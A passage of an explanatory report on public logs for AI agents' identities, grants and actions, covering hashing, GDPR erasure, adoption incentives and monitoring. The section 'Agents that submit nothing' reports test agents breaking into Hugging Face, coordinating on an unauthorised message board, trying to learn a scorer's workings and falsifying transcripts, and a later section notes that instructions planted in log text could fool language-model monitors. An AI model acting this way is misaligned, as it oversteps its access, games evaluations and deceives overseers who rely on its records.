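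In March 2025, a trader on Hyperliquid held a bet of about $500 million against bitcoin, and others openly organised on social media to force its closure. They failed, and the trader left with a profit, but only after adding collateral to defend a position that a private exchange would have kept secret.

Openness can also make trading cheaper. Hyperliquid offers an order type called TWAP, which splits a large trade into small pieces at 30-second intervals and publishes the trade's full size and duration at the start. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, compared about 465,000 of these orders with 4.3 million large trades that were split up without an announcement. At typical volatility, the announced orders moved the price about 9 basis points less than comparable unannounced ones, or $450 on a $500,000 order. Other traders also offered more to trade against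 while the announced orders were running.

Barone and Lillo's explanation follows a 1991 theory by Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer. Someone who announces a trade is probably not acting on secret information, so others can safely offer a better price. Because these traders chose to announce, the result doesn't show that forcing everyone to publish their plans would lower costs. Barone and Lillo also found that unannounced orders cost more when they ran at the same time as announced orders in the same direction.

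### Moves towards private order flow

Many traders now keep their orders private until execution. On Ethereum, they can bypass the public queue and send transactions directly to the firms that build blocks. Wu and colleagues treated a trade's absence from the public queue as one sign that it came from the bots they were studying. Even with this privacy, three firms took about three-quarters of the profits, and some had exclusive arrangements with block builders.

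Other networks, called layer-2 chains, process transactions separately and settle them on Ethereum, and several have private queues. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on such networks from January to September 2025. Most of the patterns it found made no money, with median profits close to zero, and it concluded that most were not real attacks.

Bots on these networks often use trial and error instead, sending transactions that search for a profitable trade as they run. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) notes that most such attempts fail. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) studied bots on Base between June 2025 and February 2026. Those that searched this way accounted for 23% of arbitrage activity but 95% of the spam, and used a fifth of the network's computing capacity.

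Hiding the queue still leaves finished trades and open positions visible. In June 2025, Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, called for a perpetual futures exchange that would also hide orders and positions. Barone and Lillo also mention batch auctions, which collect orders over a short period and execute them together to reduce the advantage of arriving first.

An action receipt normally reaches a log after the action, too late for a sandwich attack, but the log publishes a grant or commitment in advance. If the manufacturer from the earlier examples publishes a $50,000 spending limit, suppliers learn how much its agent can pay. Announcing that the manufacturer needs 10,000 brackets might attract competing offers, as with the announced orders on Hyperliquid, but publishing the limit would mostly help the sellers.

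### Why a bare hash does not hide a payment

Publishing only a hash of each payment looks like an easy solution, since nobody can run a hash function backwards. But an outsider can guess the payment, hash the guess and compare the results. Amounts from $0.01 to $50,000.00 have

50,000 × 100 = 5 million

possible values. A machine that tests a billion hashes a second gets through them all in 5 milliseconds.

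Adding more details to the entry helps little if outsiders can guess those too. Including 1,000 possible sellers and 90 possible dates brings the total to 450 billion combinations, which the same machine can try in seven and a half minutes. The hash protects only information that is hard to guess, such as a long contract that outsiders have never seen.

### Salts, encryption and delay

A salt is a random number that the software adds to the entry before hashing it. With a 16-byte salt, the machine would need about 10²² years to try every possible salt for a single amount. The manufacturer keeps the salt and the payment details private. To prove the payment to an auditor, it hands over both, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

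Every entry needs its own salt. If the manufacturer reused one, equal payments would produce equal hashes, and an auditor given the salt for one payment could guess the others. If each field has its own salt and hash, the manufacturer can also reveal the date of a payment without revealing the amount.

Encryption suits records that somebody else writes, such as Sello's receipts, because the agent's owner can recover the contents from the log. A salted hash is useless without the original. But the encrypted contents stay public, so a stolen key or a future weakness in the encryption could expose them.

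The manufacturer can also log a salted hash now and publish the text and salt later. If it logs an order on 2 March and reveals it in June, readers can confirm that the text existed in March. American investment managers similarly have up to 45 days after the end of each quarter to disclose their holdings. Even an hour's delay would hide current positions from hunters and remove the live signal that Zhai used to forecast prices. People could still work out later which addresses trade well.

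Delaying disclosure also loses some of the benefit of logging. A forged grant that stays unreadable until June can do damage for three months, longer than DigiNotar's false Google certificate went unnoticed. The manufacturer might also refuse to reveal an embarrassing entry when it is due. Readers could see that the entry was overdue, but they would need a rule for handling it, such as ignoring any commitment whose text is late.

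### What the metadata still reveals

Even if the log hides the contents of an entry, it may show who signed it, when, and which service they were dealing with. A competitor that sees the manufacturer's agent deal with a steel supplier 40 times in a week, after months of two or three dealings a week, can guess that production is rising. Matching one entry to a known delivery may reveal which company is behind a pseudonymous key, and so link that company to every other entry the key has signed.

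The manufacturer could use a new key for each grant, or submit entries in batches at fixed times and mix in empty ones. These measures also make honest checking harder, because sellers cannot add up spending under a $50,000 grant unless they can tell which purchases belong to it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, proposed three tests for anonymous data in draft guidelines of July 2026. According to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*, the data must not single out one person's record, allow anyone to link it to that person's record elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about the person. Data that fails a test needs further assessment. A householder's log entry with a lasting key and a time to the nearest second would probably fail the linking test,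 because the shop's records would contain the same time.

### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, which conflicts with a log that never removes anything. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered the same problem for blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), and adopted the current version on 7 July 2026.

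These guidelines concern shared ledgers without central management, which excludes a log run by one organisation. The GDPR still applies to such a log if it holds personal data, and much of the EDPB's reasoning would also apply because readers may copy each entry and keep it indefinitely.

Company information is generally not personal data, but agent logs could contain plenty of information about people, such as a grant signed by a householder or the names of employees who approve wire transfers under Schrock's protocol. Signing keys can also be personal data. During its public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected requests to exclude all wallet addresses from the definition of personal data, even those that could identify someone. It also rejected the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR. Under its guidelines, technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply.

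The EDPB's advice is to keep personal data off the blockchain and, where a record there is necessary, to store only something that proves the data exists. Erasure then means deleting whatever connects that record to a person. How well this works depends on the form of the entry:

| What the log holds | What has to disappear | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Every copy of the log entry | Any copy that a reader has kept |
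| Unsalted hash | Every copy of the hash | A hash that anyone can test guesses against |
| Encrypted text | Every copy of the key | Text that may become readable if the encryption fails |
| Salted hash | Every copy of the salt and the original | A hash that nobody should be able to link to the original |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | The original and the secret number used with it | A value that reveals nothing, however much computing power an attacker has |

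The last row refers to a cryptographic technique, not an agent's promise. One example is Pedersen's method, which hides quantities but still lets others add them up.

The EDPB considers a salted hash personal data for as long as the salt and the original exist, and says that an unsalted hash generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain. Its advice on salted hashes is not entirely consistent. It prefers them to storing the data itself, but elsewhere advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, because erasure is so difficult. It recommends other tools for systems that do not need a blockchain's strong protection against alteration.

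A log can keep working after an erasure if its designers plan for it. The tree needs only the hash of each entry, so the log operator can store the salts and texts separately, delete them on request and still supply inclusion and consistency proofs. Deletion doesn't erase the text if the log has already published it, as certificate logs do, because monitors will have copied it. The log operator also cannot delete copies of a salt that the manufacturer has given to an auditor or a supplier, so each recipient has to delete its own.

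Erasing the salt also makes the entry useless as evidence. If a householder's agent ordered a $12,000 kitchen and the householder then had the salt erased, the seller could no longer prove that the remaining hash referred to the order. The GDPR allows people to keep data they need for legal claims, so the seller could keep its copy of the salt and the order while a dispute was still possible. Other laws may require longer storage. The guidelines cite EU rules that require some financial firms to keep customer and transaction records for at least five years after the business relationship ends.

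The EDPB says identifiers and keys also need a time limit. Deleting the salt for the kitchen order would leave the householder's key and the time of the entry in the log. If the householder's agent had used a different key for each purchase, the seller could have deleted its record of which customer the key belonged to, and the rest of the log would not have revealed the householder's name.

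## Who would submit entries, and who would refuse unlogged agents

A manufacturer that doesn't want competitors to see its agent's grants and purchases can simply leave them out of the log. Certificate issuers can't do this, because browsers reject unlogged certificates and nobody will pay for a certificate that browsers reject. A public log of agents needs somebody to refuse unlogged agents in the same way, unless those who could submit entries would do so voluntarily.

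### What each party gains by leaving an entry out

| Entry | Likely submitter | What that party gains by leaving it out | Who else could submit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent operator, through a registry | Less work, and secrecy for unannounced agents | Hardly anyone, since the registry has to check who controls the name |
| Grant | The principal | Secrecy about its limits | Any seller that has seen the signed grant |
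| Commitment | Whoever makes the promise | The chance to promise the same goods twice | Whoever receives the promise |
| Action | The agent operator | The chance to hide a mistake | The service that the agent used |

Like a certificate log, an agent log could accept signed grants and commitments from anyone who holds them. If the manufacturer's agent showed the supplier an unlogged grant, the supplier could log it before shipping the brackets. The manufacturer might object, because this would publish its $50,000 limit. Letting any holder submit entries suits commitments better, because a buyer promised 10,000 brackets wants that promise on record before any other buyer's, just as a lender wants to file its notice first.

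Agent operators would have to register their agents' identities themselves, and honest operators have mild reasons to do so. Under Courtney and colleagues' plan for the Agent Name Service (ANS), independent services would combine log entries with outside evidence to give each agent a numerical score. An operator could raise its agent's score by proving which company it is or by attaching a proof of logging to the agent's card. GoDaddy gives every agent in its registry an "ANS-verified" badge, which it says helps users tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones. But a fraudster with a look-alike domain could also earn the badge, and an honest agent without one loses nothing unless someone refuses to deal with it for that reason.

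GoDaddy also sells domain names, so it gains if every agent needs one. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises this commercial interest as a concern about the domain industry's competing proposals for agent identity.

Records of agents' actions are the hardest entries to collect. The software firm that runs the agent is the likely submitter, but it also has the most to hide after a bad purchase. The seller could submit a receipt instead, though it gains little by doing so and may not want to if it never shipped the goods.

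### Merchants and other counterparties

No public agent log yet has an enforcer comparable to the web browsers that reject unlogged certificates. Neither the Agent Name Service project's home page nor its April draft names a company that refuses unregistered agents.

The supplier is an obvious candidate to refuse unlogged agents, because it deals with the agent before shipping anything and can still protect itself. It has less reason to protect the manufacturer. If the agent exceeds its $50,000 grant and the payment still clears, the supplier has made a sale that would otherwise have gone to another seller. Merchants will probably check most carefully where they bear the loss themselves, such as when a cardholder reverses a thief's payment.

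A merchant also has to recognise when a customer is an agent. Browsers don't have this problem with websites, because every encrypted connection begins with a certificate. An agent can log in to its owner's account through an ordinary web browser and look like its owner. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser had shopped on Amazon while posing as an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same rights as the customer it works for. A shop that refused every visitor without a logged identity would lose its human customers, so it can refuse only the agents it recognises.

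### Platforms, tool hosts and directories

The company that hosts an agent, or runs the gateway between an agent and its tools, sees requests before they take effect, including those that involve no payment. A few large platforms could require logging for many agents at once, much as a few browser makers did for website certificates. But a platform that refused an unlogged agent would lose the customer's fees. The customer could move to a competitor, or run a freely downloadable model on its own machine, with no platform to refuse it. A platform that runs its own agents would have to enforce the rule against itself.

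A company that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is in much the same position as the bracket supplier. It can check an agent before answering, and it loses business if it refuses.

Search engines and marketplaces for agents could decline to list unregistered ones. This would help a manufacturer find a genuine supplier's agent, but it would do little for the supplier, because a buying agent can place an order without appearing in any directory.

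### Payment networks

A small number of card networks and banks approve payments before the money moves. A network that refuses a payment loses its fee, which is usually less than the merchant's profit on the sale.

Two payment networks already keep lists of agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, announced in April 2025, relies on agents that Mastercard has registered and verified. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, approved agents sign their requests so that merchants can recognise them. Neither relied on a public log at launch. Merchants have to trust the network's list, and outsiders have no consistency proof that nobody has rewritten it.

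A payment check misses anything that involves no payment, such as copying a customer database, and it comes too late for goods sold on credit.

### Insurers, large buyers and the law

An insurer could refuse to cover losses that unlogged agents cause. It examines an agent operator when it sells or renews a policy and doesn't see individual orders, so the refusal would come after the harm. But the operator would know the rule beforehand and have a reason to log. The insurer would lose some customers to competitors with looser terms, and the rule wouldn't affect operators without insurance.

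A large buyer, such as a carmaker, could write a logging requirement into its contracts with suppliers before their agents can do much harm. It would receive fewer bids, probably losing those from smaller suppliers first. The requirement would cover only dealings with that buyer.

A legislature can require logging from agent operators who have no commercial reason to do it, but courts usually act after harm has occurred. Courtney and colleagues see regulators moving towards mandatory, verifiable agent identity. They cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and a request by a centre at NIST, the US standards institute, for public comments on agent security. This evidence is thin, because Article 50 is about telling people they are dealing with an AI system, which a line of text can do, and a request for comments imposes no duty on anyone. A law might do more by requiring payment networks to refuse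 unlogged agents, since the networks see each payment in time to stop it.

### When the log cannot be reached

An enforcer needs a rule for when it can't get an answer. Certificate Transparency mostly avoids this problem because browsers never contact a log, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the logs for an hour.

If the log doesn't respond, ANS's Gold check falls back to Silver, which relies on the server's certificate and its fingerprint in DNS. The client only records the downgrade.

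Suppose an attacker has a false certificate for the supplier's domain and controls the network that the manufacturer's agent uses. A Gold check would expose the certificate, because its fingerprint differs from the one in the log, so the attacker blocks all traffic to the log. If the supplier signs its DNS records, the fingerprint there still exposes the fraud. If the supplier doesn't sign them, the agent has to ignore that fingerprint and rely on the certificate check alone, which the attacker can pass. The agent pays, and the manufacturer later finds a note of the downgrade in its own records.

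Signed DNS records don't help against a dishonest supplier whose registration the authority has revoked. The draft lets suppliers use their own server certificates and relies on them to delete their own DNS records after a revocation. A supplier that kept its certificate and records would pass the weaker checks whenever the log was down, and it could bring the log down by flooding it with requests. The draft sets an uptime target of 99.9% for the registration authority but none for the log.

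*ans-verify*, a software library for checking ANS agents, is stricter and by default rejects the agent if anything goes wrong. A merchant can relax this by accepting a saved copy of the log's earlier answer, up to an age the merchant sets. But the strict default lets an attacker who floods the log stop every honest sale too.

The library has an optional feature that reduces this dependence. The agent attaches its proof of logging and a signed statement of its current status, which expires. The merchant can check both without contacting the log, and a revoked agent can use its last statement only until it expires. If the attachments are missing, as they might be with an impostor, the merchant can have the library query the log or reject the agent.

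Another of the library's defaults is weaker. The library finds the log through a pointer in DNS and, unless the merchant lists the log addresses it trusts, follows that pointer to any address. An attacker who can forge DNS answers could then send the library to their own server without having to block the real log.

### How many honest agents must log before refusal pays

Consider a merchant that earns $10 on an honest order and loses $100 on a fraudulent one. If a share p of its unlogged orders is fraudulent, it earns on average

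10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p dollars

from each one. This is negative when p is greater than 10/110, or 1 in 11. Above that rate, the merchant does better to refuse every unlogged agent.

Suppose a seller receives 1,000 orders from agents, 20 of them fraudulent. The fraud rate is 2%, far below 1 in 11. If honest agents start logging and fraudsters don't, fraud will make up a larger share of the remaining unlogged orders.

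| Honest orders from logged agents | Honest orders from unlogged agents | Fraudulent orders | Profit from accepting unlogged agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 20 | $7,800 |
| 490 | 490 | 20 | $2,900 |
| 780 | 200 | 20 | $0 |
| 880 | 100 | 20 | −$1,000 |
| 980 | 0 | 20 | −$2,000 |

The merchant gains by refusing unlogged agents only when they place fewer than 200 honest orders. If every agent places the same number of orders, about 80% of honest agents have to log before this merchant has a reason to require logging. Until then, an honest agent gets nothing from the merchant for logging, so each side waits for the other.

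The 80% figure also assumes that fraudsters never log. If 10 of the 20 fraudulent orders came from logged agents, the merchant would need about 90% of honest agents to log. If all 20 did, refusing unlogged agents would never pay, because every unlogged agent would be honest. An ANS registration requires little more than a domain name, so a fraudster who expects to make $100 an order might well register. The merchant gains from refusing unlogged agents only if registering exposes fraudsters to some risk, such as being linked to a real company.

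Some refused customers may place the same order again with a logged agent or in person. If half did, the merchant would lose an average of $5 instead of $10 by refusing an honest order, and 59% would be enough.

### Ways to reach that point

Certificate Transparency also needed wide adoption before browsers could reject unlogged certificates, but a limited number of issuers handled all the certificates, so Google could deal with them directly and introduce its requirement in stages. Agents could follow a similar path if the large platforms registered their customers' agents by default. If three platforms ran 80% of honest agents, registration by those three would make adoption wide enough.

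The ANS draft allows a platform to register agents for its customers, but the draft's target for a registration authority is only 1,000 registrations an hour. At that rate, one authority would need about six weeks to register a million agents once, and ANS requires a new registration for every change to the software. If 80% of honest agents registered but were split evenly between two competing logs, a merchant that relied on only one log could accept just 40% of honest agents and would lose $3,880 by refusing the rest.

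Some merchants could start refusing unlogged agents earlier than others. A shop that earns $10 on a gift card and loses $1,000 when the payment is fraudulent breaks even at 1 fraud in 101 orders. If 2% of agents' orders were fraudulent, the shop would do better to turn all agents away than to accept them all. A log that fraudsters avoided would let it accept honest agents.

Instead of refusing unlogged agents, merchants could text cardholders to confirm their orders. Suppose each text costs $1, including the cost of customers who give up, and the texts stop every fraud. Texting for all 1,000 orders would cost $1,000 and save $2,000, so it would be worthwhile even before any agents were logged. The merchant could then exempt logged agents, giving honest operators a faster checkout in return for logging. It would have no more reason than before to refuse unlogged agents, but it could encourage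 logging without refusing them.

Payment networks could change these sums by shifting who bears the loss. In October 2015, the big card networks in the United States moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud onto whichever side, shop or bank, had not adopted chip cards. If banks currently absorbed $60 of the $100 loss, the merchant would lose $40 and would refuse unlogged agents only once 92% of honest agents logged. If the networks made the merchant bear the full loss on unlogged orders, that figure would fall back to 80%. If they also covered its losses on logged orders, the merchant would have a reason to steer customers towards logging.

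Sello has a different adoption problem, because the services have to submit the receipts. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera suggests three things that might persuade them.

A regulator could require operators to submit entries. The EU's AI Act already calls for automatic logging by high-risk AI systems, and Figuera hopes that the European Commission or a similar body will specify a receipt format that Sello could meet. But operators can meet the existing duty with private logs that no one else signs, so it doesn't create a need for Sello.

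Payment systems for agents could pay only services that issue receipts. This is probably the most promising of the three options, because a seller that wants its $12,000 will issue a receipt to get it. Figuera calls it a problem of market design. A payment company that imposed the rule alone might lose sellers to competitors, and services that agents use without paying would have no reason to comply.

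Services that offer receipts might also charge more. A 0.5% premium on the $12,000 bracket order is $60, which the manufacturer should pay if the receipt has at least a 1 in 200 chance of saving it the whole $12,000. The premium might be a good bargain for a company that distrusts the firm running its agent, but Figuera concedes that owners would first have to learn what receipts are worth.

### Agents that submit nothing

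In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test that included some impossible tasks, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

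None of the logs in this report would have received an entry announcing the attack, because OpenAI had not authorized it and agents trying to deceive a scorer had no reason to report themselves. A rule against unlogged agents would not have kept them out either. A merchant can turn away an agent that asks to buy something, but an intruder gets in without asking, by exploiting a weakness in a computer system.

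The message board is a harder case for logged authority, because the agents had permission to use the system it was on. They made the board out of folders in the cache of Artifactory, the package store from which OpenAI let them install software, and this took only the permissions they needed to install packages. If Artifactory had required a logged identity and a logged grant, the agents could have shown both and still used their access to send messages. Preventing this requires a package store that keeps each user's activity separate, which METR understands Artifactory was not designed to do.

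Records from the agents' side would also have been unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. If OpenAI's software had signed and logged an action receipt for each of those commands, some validly signed entries would have been false. The messages were better evidence. METR worked from the package store's copy of the board, which supports Figuera's case for taking records from the system an agent acts on. OpenAI could supply that copy without a public log.

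Refusing unlogged agents could matter more after a break-in, if escaped agents tried to rent servers or buy services. Cloud companies and payment networks that dealt only with logged agents would make this harder. But an agent that had stolen a customer's password and card details could pose as the customer, and the cloud company would see an ordinary human order.

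## Who would watch the logs, and what counts as a wrong entry

Refusing to deal with unlogged agents would fill the log with entries, but a false entry would still do harm unless someone read it and knew it was false. In Certificate Transparency, domain owners can recognize false entries because they know which certificates they ordered. With agents, who can recognize a false entry depends on the kind of entry.

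### One false entry of each kind

Suppose four bad entries about the manufacturer reach the log.

| Kind of entry | The bad entry | Who could recognise it | What they would compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An impostor's key, listed as another agent of buyer.example | The manufacturer | A list of its agents |
| Grant | A $500,000 grant that a thief signed with the manufacturer's stolen key | The manufacturer | A list of the grants it has signed |
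| Commitment | A promise to buy 10,000 brackets that a thief signed with the agent's stolen key | The manufacturer, with some work | The agent's own records |
| Action | A $12,000 payment for brackets that went to a fraudster | The manufacturer, its bank or the supplier | The order, the delivery and the account number |

The identity entry is the closest to a false certificate. The manufacturer knows which agents it runs, so it can spot an entry for one it doesn't. Under the Agent Name Service (ANS), the impostor would first have to pass the domain check, perhaps by briefly taking over the manufacturer's DNS. The rules of Courtney and colleagues would then make the damage worse, because a registration by a different organisation at purchasing.buyer.example would get the real agent permanently revoked.

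The manufacturer can recognise the forged grant if it has a complete list of the grants it signed. Keeping that list is easy when one program signs every grant, and harder when 20 managers can each sign from a phone. If the log held only the hash of each grant, with no name attached, the manufacturer would not know which entries to check.

A logged commitment can be wrong in two ways. It may break a stated rule, such as a ban on promising more brackets than the supplier has in stock, and anyone who can read the entries can check that. Or it may be a promise that nobody acting for the manufacturer made. The manufacturer never sees most of what its agent agrees to, so it has to search the agent's records to find out, and those are unreliable if somebody has hijacked the agent. If the agent did make the promise, the entry is accurate even if the manufacturer regrets it.

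Actions are the hardest entries to check. Suppose the log shows that a manufacturer's agent made three payments of $12,000 for brackets. One bought brackets at a fair price, one paid a duplicate invoice from the supplier, and one went to a fraudster who had hidden instructions in an invoice. The three entries look alike, and all three signatures are valid. To tell them apart, a monitor would need the manufacturer's orders, delivery notes and bank statements. If the log encrypts its receipts, as Sello's does, outsiders can't even read the entries.

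### Twelve certificates that the owner missed

A watcher with the right knowledge can still miss wrong entries. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, runs a certificate log and a monitoring service, but it missed false certificates for the address of its own public DNS service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian issuer, signed 12 of these certificates between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had made them for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

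The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare said its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that name an IP address instead of a domain. It also said its alerts were too numerous for staff to review by hand, so it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare's customers had the same problem with routine alerts. Certificates renew automatically, some of them six times a year, and each renewal produced an email. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that one customer turned the alerts off on every site and admitted they had stopped reading them by the end.

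Cloudflare now compares each log entry with its records of certificates it has ordered for customers. It compares public keys, which it generates before ordering, because a precertificate reaches the log before Cloudflare receives the finished certificate. If the key in the log entry matches one on record, Cloudflare sends no alert. It still alerts customers to every certificate it did not order.

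The same method would work for grants. The manufacturer's signing software could record the hash of each grant before submitting it, and a monitor could ignore matching entries and report the rest. This would expose grants made by a thief who had copied the key, but not by one who had broken into the signing software, because the software would record those grants too.

### When the hired monitor misses something

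Most domain owners who want monitoring rely on somebody else's service. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, counted 12 such services and explained that few owners do the work themselves because a monitor has to process every new record to find the few that matter to one owner. The logs received about 6 million new records a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022.

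These services also miss certificates. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic study of them and tested five. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of the earlier experiments, none returned every certificate for all 6,000 randomly chosen domains, and the results left out between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates.

Some gaps came from small design flaws that an attacker could exploit. Entrust Search, for example, was case-sensitive. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as www.facebook.com, and a search for the lowercase name would not have found it.

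Sun and colleagues proposed "watchers", which send the same query to several monitors, combine the answers and look for certificates that one monitor left out. In trials on six monitors, their prototype found 14 likely design or programming faults. The method works because certificate monitors all answer the same public question. Two firms monitoring the manufacturer's payments could check each other in this way only if the manufacturer gave both its payment records.

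*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) examines who is to blame when an owner finds a false certificate in use after its hired monitor raised no alarm. In a variant of the system that uses receipts, the owner can show that the monitor failed. The owner can also test a monitor at random or use several. The manufacturer could run such a test by logging a small, harmless grant that it had deliberately left off its list and checking whether the monitor raises an alert.

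### What ANS's integrity monitors check

The ANS draft specifies a different kind of monitor. A certificate monitor looks for entries in the log that are wrong. ANS's "Agent Integrity Monitors" assume that the log entry is right and look for live records that no longer match it. They run three checks:

- whether the agent's DNS records still exist and carry valid signatures;
- whether the agent's card, if it has one, still has the hash in the log;
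- whether the descriptions of its interfaces still have the hashes given in the card.

An impostor who keeps its own records in order would pass all three checks, and so would a supplier that had quietly changed its agent's model. The draft defines no role for a service that would alert the manufacturer when a new agent appears under its name, although anyone could build one because the log's entries are public.

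Suppose the supplier has registered its sales agent with ANS. An attacker breaks into the supplier's DNS account and changes the record that leads to the agent's card, so buyers receive a card from the attacker's server. The draft includes a sample report of such a change.

1. A monitor looks up the record and compares it with the log. The draft's target is to notice a DNS change within 24 hours, so the attacker may have a day. If the monitor gets no answer at all, it must treat the agent as unreachable and try again, not report a mismatch.
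2. The monitor publishes a signed report that gives the expected and the actual value. Each report must contain cryptographic proof, although the sample shows none. If the supplier signs its DNS records, the altered record would carry a signature that serves as proof. Otherwise, others have only the monitor's word.
3. The registration authority must not act on one monitor's report. It waits for a quorum, whose size the draft leaves open.
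4. The authority makes its own comparison. If it finds the mismatch too, it publishes a suppression event in the log, and search services that follow the log remove the agent from their results.

If the attacker restores the original record before the authority looks, the authority will find nothing wrong. Suppression also does little to protect buyers who already know the agent's address. The draft's registration states do not include "suppressed", so it is unclear whether a buyer running the Gold check would see the agent as active.

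Suppression is reversible, but the draft does not specify who lifts it or when it should lead to revocation. The authority must revoke a registration if the domain changes owner, and it also revokes one if the domain keeps failing the ownership check. Neither applies to a supplier that still owns its domain. This case would probably end with the supplier repairing its DNS or asking for revocation itself.

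A competitor could set up ten monitors and have them all falsely report the supplier's agent. The draft does not stop one party from running several monitors, so the reports would meet any quorum of ten or fewer. But the authority would compare the records itself, find that they matched, and take no action against the agent. The false reports would also be public and signed, so the ten monitors would lose credibility.

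A burst of false reports about thousands of agents could do more harm, because the authority would have to check each agent and might reach a real report late. The draft mentions rate limits as a general defence against flooding, but limiting reports could also delay honest monitors. A competitor could get the supplier suppressed only by causing a real mismatch, such as by breaking into the supplier's DNS account.

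### Language models as monitors

Matching entries against a list works for identities and grants, and needs no AI. A language model could help with actions, where somebody has to judge, for example, whether a payment makes sense. Its usefulness would depend mainly on how often it raised false alarms.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 action in 100,000 is improper, and that a model catches 90% of improper actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of proper ones. The manufacturer's agent makes 200 calls a day, so the model would raise a false alarm about every five days and catch an improper action about every 550 days. The manufacturer would get around 110 false alarms for each real one and might well stop reading the alerts, as Cloudflare's customer did.

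The result improves if simple matching comes first. If software can match 195 of the 200 calls with an order, a delivery or a supplier's receipt, and every improper action is among the other five, the model would raise a false alarm about every 200 days, or roughly three for each real one. But if a fraudulent invoice copied a genuine order, the payment would pass the matching and the model would never check it.

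A model that reads logged records is also limited by their accuracy. For example, a monitor that read only the transcripts OpenAI's agents had partly falsified could have missed the falsification. An attacker could put instructions to the monitor in an entry's free text. If two of ANS's monitors ran on the same model, the same trick might fool both, so a quorum of two would be weaker than it looked.

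### Who would pay for the watching

Certificate monitoring is often free for the domain owner. Cloudflare offers it on every plan and has it switched on for more than 650,000 customer domains, though that figure does not show what share of domain owners use monitoring. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* describes the feature as opt-in, which suggests that many customers have never switched it on. Cloudflare can afford to offer it free because one copy of the logs serves all its customers.

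Watching for false identities and grants could work in the same way. If a million agents each received one new grant a day, they would add a million entries daily, a fifteenth of what certificate monitors handled in 2022. A domain seller such as GoDaddy could include alerts with the domain, and the manufacturer would have a reason to use them because it could lose money to a forged grant. A log of every call would add 200 million entries a day, about 13 times the certificate load, and a monitor could judge few of them without private records. The manufacturer's accountants already compare payments with orders without a public log.

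It is unclear who would pay for ANS's integrity monitors. They mostly protect buyers who have not yet dealt with the supplier, and no single buyer gains enough to pay for them. The supplier might pay, but it would then be hiring the firms that report on it. The draft also lists the integrity monitor as part of the registration authority's own system. If the authority ran all the monitors, it would be checking its own reports, and the quorum would not provide an independent check.

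The quorum makes monitoring more expensive, because at least two monitors must cover each agent before anyone's report can have an effect. Monitoring takes little computing, since checking a million agents once a day means about 12 checks a second. Services that score agents' reputations may be the most likely to pay for it, because they would read the log anyway and could sell the results.

### What happens after a finding

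Revocation, compensation and punishment all have to happen outside a log. *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs, notes that mechanisms outside the logs play an important part in Certificate Transparency, and the Fina case shows how much depends on them. The logs already held the evidence when an outsider wrote about the certificates on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then misjudged two reports sent to it directly, and its team took up the matter only after a message on a public mailing list on 3 September. Within about an hour and a half, it had notified Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

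If an agent were falsely registered at the manufacturer's own domain, the registration authority could act as Fina did and revoke the entry. But if the impostor used a look-alike domain, the registration would follow the rules, and the manufacturer would have to dispute it. The draft leaves arbitration of disputes to a future paper on governance.

The manufacturer could revoke the thief's $500,000 grant and the stolen key on its own, but it would have to wait for sellers to learn of the revocation and could not recover goods they had already shipped. It could not cancel an improper promise or payment on its own. It would have to ask the other side to release it from the promise or refund the money, and if that failed, go to its bank, an insurer or a court.

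The log might even weaken the manufacturer's position. A seller that shipped goods to the thief could show that it had checked a logged grant with a valid signature, and that the entry had been public for a week without objection from the manufacturer.

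## Preventing a log from showing different histories to different readers

A seller can use a week of public silence as evidence against the manufacturer only if both were reading the same log. A dishonest log operator can keep two versions of the log and choose which one each reader sees.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has promised a supplier that it will buy brackets from nobody else this year, and the supplier has logged the promise. The manufacturer wants a rival supplier as a backup, so it bribes the log operator to hide the promise from the rival. The rival checks the log, doesn't find the promise, and spends $30,000 on tooling for orders that the manufacturer has already promised to the first supplier.

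In the eight-entry tree from the first section, let the promise be the sixth entry, with hash F. The log operator builds a second tree with the same entries, except that the sixth is a routine grant with hash X.

| | What the supplier sees | What the rival sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth entry | The exclusivity promise | A routine grant |
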